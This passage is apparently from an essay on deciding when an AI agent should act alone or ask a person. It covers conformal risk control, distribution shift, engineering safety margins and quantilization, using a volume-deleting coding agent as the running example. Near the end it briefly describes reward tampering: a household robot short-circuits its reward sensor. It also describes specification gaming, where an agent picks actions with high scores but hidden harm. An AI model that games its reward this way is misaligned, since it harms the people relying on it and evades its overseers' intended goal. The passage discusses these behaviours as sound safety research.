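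The calculation also assumes that the team chose its cut-off before looking at the results. If it tries ten cut-offs on the same data and keeps the one that looks best, each cut-off's bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of cut-offs tried. With ten cut-offs, each bound must then hold with 99.5% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 5.3, and 600 trials without an error bound the error rate at 0.9% instead of 0.5%. Alternatively, the team can choose a cut-off on one set of cases and test only that cut-off on a fresh set.

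Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure keeps the correction small by testing few cut-offs. It sorts the checked cases by score and tests a cut-off in the middle. If the bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower cut-off, which accepts more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each test halves the remaining range, so 1,000 cases need only ten tests. A poor score doesn't invalidate the bound, but it can leave the system with little coverage or with a bound far from the target.

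Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a network that correctly classified about 93.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They set a target error rate of 1%, to hold with 99.9% confidence. On the test images, the system answered 79% of cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. They had randomly split one collection into images for choosing the cut-off and images for testing it, so the two sets were alike by design.

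### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use a set of checked cases to adjust a model's output so that it meets a chosen error level, without assuming that the model is any good. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend them from simple errors to losses of different sizes. Let α be the highest acceptable average loss and B the largest possible loss in one case. The rule is to choose the least strict cut-off at which

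(total loss on the n checked cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For the deletions, the loss is 1 when the agent acts wrongly and 0 when it acts correctly or asks. With n = 1,000, B = 1 and α = 0.005, the total loss must be no more than 4. The cut-off of 0.95 meets this limit with three errors, but the cut-off of 0.90 exceeds it with twelve.

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next case will have the largest possible loss. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule keeps at or below α.

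This guarantee is weaker than the zero-failure bound in two ways. The 0.5% is a share of all cases, including those where the agent asks, so at 70% coverage it permits an error rate of about 0.7% on accepted deletions. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the team might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a higher error rate.

In return, the method can handle losses of different sizes, provided B is at least as large as the worst possible loss. If the worst deletion has a loss of 1,000 and the acceptable average is 0.1 per decision, the team needs 9,999 checked cases, even if none of them produced a loss. If the team sets B at 50 because nobody knows that the backups are on the same volume, the guarantee doesn't cover the most serious loss.

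The loss must also never increase as the cut-off gets stricter. A loss that counts wrong actions meets this condition, because a stricter cut-off can only turn actions into questions. The error rate on accepted cases may rise, because a stricter cut-off can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that one extra case has little effect on the result.

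### Factors missing from the sample

None of these guarantees requires the agent's world model to be complete. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that one staging volume in fifty is also the production volume, both in the checked cases and in future ones. A sample of 600 accepted deletions would include about twelve shared volumes, with about a 1 in 180,000 chance of including none. The team would see the errors even if it never worked out their cause. Because the score doesn't distinguish shared volumes from separate ones, no cut-off would keep the error rate within a 0.5% limit, and the agent would have to ask every time.

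Like the Good–Turing estimate, the guarantees require that the checked cases come from the same distribution as the future ones. This assumption fails when a factor is missing from the sample, or rarer there than in later use. Suppose the 600 clean deletions took place at a hosting company where staging and production never share a volume, and the team then moves to a company where they share one volume in twenty. The commands and volume names look the same, so the scores are the same. The agent still accepts 60% of deletions, with an average confidence of, say, 0.995, but 5% of the accepted deletions are now wrong. That is about 30 errors in the next 600 accepted deletions, or ten times the supposed limit. The average loss from acting is now 2.5, compared with 1 for asking a question.

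The agent's confidence would not change, so the team would discover the problem only by checking results. More data from the first company would not have helped. With 60,000 clean deletions, the bound would have been 0.005%, but the error rate after the move would still have been 5%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19 because its training data contained none.

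If the team knows what has changed, it can reweight its data. For example, if shared volumes were 1 in 500 of the checked cases and are now 1 in 50, each shared-volume case should count about ten times as much. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control to shifted data in this way. Large weights may require a larger sample, and capping them generally biases the estimate. Reweighting cannot help if the sample contains no shared volumes.

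### Abstaining under shifted data

Goldwasser and colleagues looked for a guarantee that would hold for any new cases, including ones chosen by an adversary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of new, unlabelled examples. It trains a classifier on the labelled data, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, because the training data gives no way to tell which is right. It repeats the search until it finds no classifier that disagrees with the first on many of the remaining examples.

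Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with enough data, Rejectron makes few errors on new cases and rejects few cases of the kind it was trained on. They can't guarantee that it will reject few of the new cases, because it should reject them all if they are all unfamiliar. By their formula, even a fairly simple family of classifiers (with a VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, of 10) needs about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to keep errors on new cases below 10% and rejections of familiar ones below 5%.

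The proof also assumes that the rule linking a case to its right answer stays the same, which can fail when the agent's description of a case omits a relevant factor. If the agent sees only a volume's name and size, a volume with the same description may be safe to delete at the first company but not at the second. Every rival classifier receives that same description, so Rejectron has no disagreement to find. Rejectron might do better if the second company's volumes had an unfamiliar identifier, because it could then reject them even if nobody knew why the difference mattered.

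Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where even the best available classifier has an error rate of η on both old and new data. No method can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below some constant multiple of √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the training data, deciding whether a whole environment is too unfamiliar is computationally equivalent to judging each action separately. Even for classifiers that divide cases with a flat boundary, an efficient solution to either problem would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears for these classifiers if the learner can first request labels for cases it chooses. *Iterative Chow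 Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for another setting, in which polynomials closely approximate the classifiers from above and below.

An agent can satisfy any limit on errors by asking about almost everything, so an operator may also want a minimum coverage. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must either guarantee both or give no guarantee. They assume that only the mix of cases changes, and that no kind of case becomes more than a fixed number of times as common as before. Even so, they prove that no procedure works for every such change when the new mix is otherwise unknown, however large the sample. A factor that was absent from the old data also violates their second assumption, because no finite multiple of zero gives its new frequency.

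Liu and colleagues also ran 1,024 simulated settings. Their method certified 583 of them when it had the exact weights for the new mix but only 8 when it had to estimate them, with no false guarantees in either case. A simpler method without the safeguards violated its guarantee to a statistically significant degree in 662. On real data, they tried to transfer a guarantee from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, a set about news stories, but their method did not certify one. An agent that gets this result in a new environment has a reason to go back to asking until people have checked some cases there.

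### From single answers to sequences of actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early application to language-model agents. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model scores all five. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

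Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using conformal prediction. They collected 400 examples with known correct answers and chose a cut-off low enough to keep the correct option in the desired share of cases. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest score the model gave a correct action at any step. A single cut-off then covers the whole task, even though each action affects what the robot sees next.

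In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target was to complete 75% of tasks. The robot completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee also held with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards certain answer letters. KnowNo compensated by asking for help in 86% of cases in the kitchen setting, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

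The guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, so the rate can be higher among those in which the robot acts alone. In the kitchen tests, the target error rate was 15%, and the robot acted without help in 33% of cases. If all the errors fell in those cases, 45% of its unassisted choices could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. A developer who cares about unsupervised actions should also measure selective risk.

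Omitted factors also affected the kitchen results. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out the chosen action, the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and the person answers faithfully. The "option not listed" choice covers actions missing from the list, but not unknown consequences of the listed actions. If the description doesn't mention that a bowl is metal, the robot may be left with a single option and not ask.

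Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and extend the method to other decisions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that fewer wrong options stay above the cut-off, and reports fewer requests for help. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to messages between robots that explore together. It also describes an earlier system, Explore until Confident, that uses the method to decide when a robot has seen enough to answer a question.

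Errors at single steps add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of error, about 22% of tasks will contain at least one error when the errors are independent, but only 0.5% will when the errors always occur together. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with a counterexample that an agent can be calibrated at every step but not for the task as a whole. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

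A team that wants a guarantee for whole tasks should therefore count tasks as its trials. Six hundred tasks without a failure support an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate per task, even if steps within a task depend on each other. To get the same assurance for a 50-step task by testing separate steps, without assuming that errors are independent, the team would need a bound of 0.01% per step, which takes about 30,000 independent steps without an error.

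*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that act in sequence. The agent learns from recordings of an expert in two environments. Recordings from the first include the expert's actions, while those from the second, new environment show only the situations the expert encountered. The agent follows one policy that fits the first set of recordings, compares it at every step with a small group of others that fit equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would require a number of recordings that grows with the square of the task's length. Checking whole sequences removes this dependence on length, except for any effect of length on the total loss over a task.

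The guarantee covers how much worse than the expert the agent does before it stops, and doesn't count any harm that happens afterwards. That suits a car that can pull over safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The method also requires an expert to have already worked in the new environment. And if the recorded situations don't show that two environments share a volume, all the policies may agree on the deletion, and the agent will go ahead.

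## Safety margins in engineering

Engineers who design bridges and aircraft seldom see hundreds of comparable structures fail, so they can rarely measure an error rate. Instead they make each structure stronger than their calculations require. The factor of safety is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which should withstand twice the highest load it will meet in practice. Some safety reserves are an added amount rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

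Aircraft designers start from the limit load, which *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* (Larsen and Raju) defines as the highest load expected on a structure during its lifetime, anywhere in the fleet. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) generally requires a safety factor of 1.5, so a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must hold 150. Nobody derived this factor from theory. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) reports that the nominal factor was 2 in the early 1920s. The US Army Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then, aircraft built to roughly that factor were flying safely.

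Loads above the limit are rare but do occur. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeded its maximum speed and still landed with everyone alive. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 met a gust well beyond its design limit and broke up.

Engineers disagree about what the safety factor is for. Hansson, drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five dangers it should guard against: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Zipay and colleagues define the aircraft factor much more narrowly, as covering loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They exclude mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variable materials and misdrilled holes, and consider it luck if the spare strength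 saves a badly made part.

Hansson's list describes what spare strength can protect against in practice, whatever its designers intended. Zipay and colleagues warn designers not to use up that strength in advance through careless analysis, because then none is left to withstand a gust. Similarly, a developer who sets a margin for factors that nobody can list shouldn't treat it as a substitute for having the agent read the documentation.

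### The reliability index and its limits

A factor of safety does not give the chance of failure, which also depends on how much the strength and the load vary. The reliability index, β, measures the gap between them in standard deviations:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(standard deviation of strength² + standard deviation of load²)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and its load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The beam fails when the load exceeds the strength. If the two vary independently, strength minus load averages 50 with a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25, so β, the average divided by the standard deviation, is 2.0. If both also follow normal distributions, the chance of failure is about 2.3%.

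The mean strength here is 1.5 times the mean load. With the same means but standard deviations of 6 and 8, β is 5 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. With standard deviations of 30 and 40, β is 1 and the chance is 16%. The same ratio can therefore go with very different risks. (An aircraft's factor of 1.5 applies to an extreme load instead of an average one, so it provides much more protection than the same figure does here.)

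*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* uses this variability to argue for replacing the safety factor with a probability of failure. Strength divided by load is a random quantity, so a single value indicates only roughly where its distribution lies. Larsen and Raju add that probabilities let designers balance reliability against weight.

Building codes combine the two approaches. They use separate factors for each kind of load and each way a part can fail, chosen to give about the same reliability as older structures but with less variation between structures. Larsen and Raju quote typical American values of 1.2 for a building's own weight, 1.6 for the load on its floors and 0.90 for the strength of a steel member in tension. The floor load gets a larger factor than the building's weight because it is harder to predict. If a steel bar in tension carries 50 units of each load, its nominal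 strength must be at least (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50)/0.90, or about 156 units.

Very small probabilities are hard to calculate reliably because they depend on the extreme ends of the distributions, where engineers have little data. Hansson points out that engineers often can't tell from measurements of a material which of several standard distributions is right. In the example with β = 2, replacing the normal distributions with lognormal ones of the same means and standard deviations raises the chance of failure only from 2.3% to 2.9%, but in the example with β = 5, it multiplies the chance by about nine.

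Better data would solve that problem, but Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The estimated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, so they fail a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

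Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge whether a safety measure works, but in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian calculation should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still add other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness.

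The lifeboat argument is persuasive because lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship, but it gives no way to work out how many to carry or how much spare strength is enough. The aircraft safety factor is supported by decades of flights, while the designer of a new kind of system has no such record. One way to choose a number is to look at how wrong earlier risk calculations were.

### Comparing risk estimates with history

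*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett for NASA, distinguishes known risk from the risk due to unknown or underrated causes. Known risk is the chance of loss computed from the causes that a model contains. The margin ratio is the risk due to unknown or underrated causes divided by the known risk.

Engineers knew before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before the loss of Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. The margin ratio covers underestimated causes like these as well as causes missing from the model, so it is broader than the catch-all probability, which covers only the missing ones.

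After the Columbia accident, NASA made a detailed risk model of the Shuttle, which other analysts used to calculate, with hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on each earlier flight. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what the same kind of model would have given without knowledge of the two accidents, by resetting the probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure. For the first flight, the chance of losing the crew was about 1 in 12 with hindsight and 1 in 42 without it. Before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the risk with hindsight was about five times the risk without it, and before the 87th it was about three times.

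The figure of five assumes a thorough assessment, which NASA did not have at the time. A 1982 estimate based on engineering judgement put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The hindsight figure for the first flight was at least 80 times as high. An agent's unsupported statement of confidence is more like the 1982 estimate than a detailed assessment.

Benjamin and colleagues counted three nuclear power accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is about four times the rate predicted for American reactors by the first detailed assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which was one per 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, a fault became a core melt because of poor control-room instruments, and at Chernobyl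 the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover. Since those two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, they suggest that the early risk may have been ten times the prediction.

Three accidents are a small sample. At the predicted rate, the expected number was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The prediction was probably too low, but a 95% interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the prediction to nearly twelve times the prediction. The higher early estimate also depends on ending the count soon after the second accident.

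Rockets provide many more failures. Across 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, 21 of 75 early launches failed, or 28%, compared with about 7% of all launches. Improving a rocket reduces both known and unknown risks, so this fourfold difference is not a margin ratio. Benjamin and colleagues separated the two kinds of risk for individual rockets, and put the total initial risk at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, the total and known risks were roughly equal.

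Reliability data for other machines support the same conclusion. Initial failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydromechanical devices and 6 times for army equipment. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two in these ratios to better technology, which leaves total risks of about six and three times the known risk. They took that factor from the Shuttle, so these figures are not fully independent evidence.

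### Setting the margin

Total risk is the known risk times one plus the margin ratio. To keep the total below a threshold, a designer therefore needs

allowed known risk = threshold / (1 + margin ratio).

Benjamin and colleagues suggest ratios for several kinds of project. They count a system as difficult if it uses new technology, combines or scales existing technology in ways its designers don't fully understand, or has tightly coupled parts, so that trouble in one quickly affects others. The last column applies the formula to a threshold of 1%.

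| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | Allowed known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation by the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights | 1% |
| About 1 | New but not difficult; at most mild time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights | 0.5% |
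| About 2 | New and difficult; moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 0.33% |
| About 2 | New and difficult; significant time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Shuttle, if it had begun with the improvements made after Columbia | 0.33% |
| About 4 | New and difficult; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; nuclear power | 0.2% |
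| Up to 9 | New technology, or existing technology taken well beyond current knowledge; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights | 0.1% |

A margin ratio of 4 is considered typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. A new coding agent built in a hurry seems to belong in that category or the one below it, if the comparison with rockets holds. Suppose the cost rule allows the agent a 2% chance of error. With a margin ratio of 4, its known risk must be no more than 0.4%, so to act without asking it would need to estimate its chance of being right as at least 0.996, instead of 0.98.

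Benjamin and colleagues restrict the ratios to cases where the known risk is consistent with detailed assessments of similar systems that have long operating records. They exclude assessments that knowingly leave out important hazards. If a team has measured its agent's error rate on checked cases, multiplying that rate by five would double-count errors from any omitted factors that occurred in the sample, because the measured rate already includes them.

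### How the margin shrinks with experience

Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk halved after about 40 flights in each of the four launch programmes. Their fitted curve falls by about 1.8% per flight. If the total risk starts at five times the known risk and the known risk stays constant, the excess disappears after ln 5/0.018, or about 89 flights. If it starts at ten times, the excess disappears after about 128 flights, close to the 125 cycles after which they allow a ratio of zero.

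They attribute the similar rates to a shared policy of trying to remove the cause of each failure, by changing the rocket's design or operation, as soon as the failure revealed it. Flying more doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, argue that engineers can learn faster by investigating every anomaly, including those that cause no harm. The faults behind both Shuttle disasters had appeared on earlier flights, but NASA's procedures had not revealed how dangerous they were.

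Larsen and Raju report that spacecraft designers usually apply an extra factor of at least 1.5 to early load calculations, on top of the factor of safety, and reduce this extra factor as the design matures. They can drop it once they have built the structure, verified the model and settled the forces the structure will meet. If the verification is inadequate, they keep an extra factor.

Learning from failures also requires tolerating some of them. If a system's chance of failure starts at 10% per use and halves every 40 uses, it will fail about five times on average in its first 125 uses. A rocket programme may accept that for uncrewed test flights. An agent's developers can let most of those failures happen on disposable copies of the real system, provided the copies have the same hidden connections.

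Running 125 cycles also does not prove that the remaining risk is small. Even if none of them fails, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 3/125, or 2.4%, so the record is far too short for an agent that must keep errors below 0.5%. It can help show that the risk has stopped falling, but the team still needs other evidence of how high the remaining risk is.

### Weak points in the method

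The margin ratios are based mainly on four launch programmes, and one row of the table describes a version of the Shuttle that never flew. For Delta, the analysis implies a ratio near zero, but the table gives about 1. Most of the rockets never had a detailed risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred their known risk from the failure records. They measured the early failure rate by the number of launches it took to produce ten failures, and they acknowledge that other methods have produced significantly higher and lower rates. They offer the ratios as guidelines and recommend other estimates where those are more appropriate.

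The Shuttle ratio depends heavily on the retrospective models. If the true risk had been 1 in 42 on every flight, the chance of losing at least one crew in the first 25 flights would still have been about 45%, so Challenger alone can't show which curve was right. The models may exaggerate the two causes that happened to produce accidents and may miss causes that never produced one, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

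A more basic assumption is that unknown risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that many safety measures work against more than one danger. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also helped against micrometeoroid damage. They accept that the argument fails when a measure addresses only one narrow scenario.

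For agents, the ratio of unknown to known risk can remain useful after a broad safety measure but mislead after a narrow one. Suppose deletions have a known risk of 0.4% and an unknown risk of 1.6%, a ratio of 4. Railway's 48-hour recovery period reduces the harm from many kinds of error, so keeping the same ratio is reasonable. But a check for one familiar mistake may halve the known risk to 0.2% and leave the unknown risk at 1.6%. The ratio is then 8 and the total risk is 1.8%, but a team that still uses 4 will calculate a total of 1%.

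The assumption fails completely when an agent is certain, because a known risk of zero stays zero whatever the ratio. A catch-all probability doesn't shrink with the agent's doubt. If the known risk is 0.01%, a ratio of 4 gives a total risk of only 0.05%, whereas the earlier 2% catch-all, with half of those cases going wrong, gives about 1%. To use a margin ratio safely, a team should take the known risk from an assessment of that type of action, not from the agent's confidence in the particular case.

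Spare strength in a wing can absorb an unexpected gust, but a stricter threshold protects an agent less directly. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.996 only rules out actions the agent is less confident about, so it won't stop a confident error caused by a factor missing from its world model. Separate backups and a recovery period are more like spare strength, because they limit the damage even when the agent's estimate is wrong.

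### Agents whose tasks and software keep changing

A project needs 125 cycles of "the same or equivalent systems" to qualify for a margin ratio of zero. An agent's past record can become less relevant when its developers replace its language model, rewrite its instructions or connect new tools, or when its users give it new kinds of work.

Even an apparently minor change can increase risk. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, and more debris struck the orbiter as a result. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this raised the total chance of losing the crew by about 80%. Youngblood and Dezfuli conclude more generally that any modification can introduce new ways to fail, so the unknown risk may never become negligible compared with the calculated risk. They regard the reliability calculated for a mature system as a rough upper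 limit. The system reaches it only if engineers remove the unknown faults without creating new ones, the model describes the remaining faults correctly, and every part performs as promised. Dezfuli also co-authored the margin ratios.

A change need not erase everything a team has learned. Delta's designers kept what worked in its predecessor, Thor, and replaced what did not, and Delta started with a much lower ratio than Atlas. Earlier experience with an agent may likewise still count after a small correction to its instructions. It is harder to rely on that experience after switching to a new language model, because the model chooses the agent's actions and developers can't easily tell which old behaviors the new one has kept.

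Suppose a team checks ten deletions a month, investigates every error and changes the model every six months. If deletions improved at the same rate as rockets, a ratio that started at 4 would fall to about 0.7 after 60 deletions. If the new model then counts as a new system, the ratio goes back to 4, and the agent never reaches 125 cycles.

Running more copies of the agent would produce 125 deletions much sooner, perhaps within an hour. But the launch programmes had time between flights to find and remove causes of failure. If an agent makes 1,000 deletions before anybody examines the first error, those deletions should count as little more than one flight.

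An agent could therefore qualify for the reduction on a narrow, stable job, such as deleting temporary volumes at one hosting company with a fixed model and fixed tools. The team would have to count cycles separately for each job and restore the margin whenever an important part changed. A general-purpose agent that receives new tasks and a new model every few months would stay near the start of the curve, so its developers should plan to keep the full margin.

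## Quantilization, or choosing at random among good ordinary actions

Every method so far judges one proposed action at a time. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates has an additional problem, since an action can score highest because it is good or because the agent overrates it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased.

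Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten worthless options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the true values of three options are one unit apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave the disappointment as 0.22.

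The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the typical value for such options. For example, if true values vary as much as the errors do, an estimate two units above average should count as one unit above. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this, as did a similar article published a year later.

Shrinking works if the errors resemble those the agent's model expects. Demski and Garrabrant treat such errors as the easiest case of Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimizes it. They worry more about a search that goes far enough to reach actions whose scores have little to do with the real goal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers it can get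 the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. They prove that even under strong simplifying assumptions, a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for corrupted rewards can still do almost as badly as possible.

A server-maintenance agent might score actions by how much disk space they free. Deleting the production volume, which also holds the backups, could well score highest. The lost data would be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the agent's score does not count.

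### A limit on hidden cost

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that seeks the top-scoring action, and MIRI's *New paper* summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of ordinary actions, such as those people have taken in the same job, weighted by how often they took them. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the best-scoring 10%. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to things people do.

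Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For those actions Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than this, and a discarded action gets zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and hidden costs are never negative, then

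Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = C/q,

where C is the average hidden cost of the base distribution.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the actions engineers take to free disk space is ruinous, doing 1,000 units of hidden harm, and that the others do no hidden harm. C is then 1. If the ruinous action frees the most space, a maximizer takes it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it 1% of the time, so it does 10 units of hidden harm on average. If the ruinous action ranks below the top tenth, the quantilizer never takes it. The developers don't need to know which action is ruinous or why.

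No other strategy achieves a higher average score with the same guarantee. If a strategy makes one action 20 times as likely as it is among people, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the strategy's average hidden cost is 20C. A guarantee of 10C therefore rules out making any action more than ten times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by making the best-scoring actions ten times as likely, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to 1. A strategy that might take an action that never occurs in the base distribution has no guarantee.

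### Choosing the fraction

Demski and Garrabrant show that if r is the highest acceptable average hidden cost, the fraction is q = C/r. With C = 1 and r = 5, the agent should draw from the top 20%.

If the score and the hidden cost are in the same units, a developer can instead choose the q with the best guaranteed result. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and C is 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q.

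| q | Average score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best fraction here is √(C/50), or about 0.14. If ordinary actions had an average hidden loss of 50 or more, plain imitation would be best. The agent can also use the guaranteed result to decide whether to ask. If a person would choose an action worth 91 and asking reduces that value by 1, asking is worth 90, more than the quantilizer can guarantee at any q.

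A team can estimate C from records of human work before the agent acts. But by the zero-failure bound, the team needs records of about 3,000 ordinary actions, none of them ruinous, to show that people take ruinous actions less than once in 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer also multiplies any error in the estimate by 10, so if C is really 3 instead of 1, the limit is 30 instead of 10.

### When the guarantee holds

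The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an action can't be better than its score suggests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. If hidden benefits can be as large as b, the limit on the average hidden cost rises from C/q to

C/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With C = 1, b = 5 and q = 0.1, the limit is 55 instead of 10. For example, 90% of ordinary actions might have a hidden benefit of 5 and the other 10% a hidden cost of 55, for an average cost of 1. If the harmful 10% also have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one of them, at a hidden cost of 55.

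This matters for an agent that can ask, because asking is an ordinary action whose benefits a simple score may leave out. Engineers sometimes check with a colleague before deleting a volume. If the score counts only the time taken and the space freed, actions that include a check will rank low and the quantilizer will discard them. It then behaves less safely than the people in its records, whose checks helped keep their average hidden cost low. The score should therefore give credit for checking, or the developer should require the check separately.

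Carey shows that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer's guarantee is worse. If a recovery period keeps every hidden loss below 3, a maximizer in the example above is guaranteed at least 97. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

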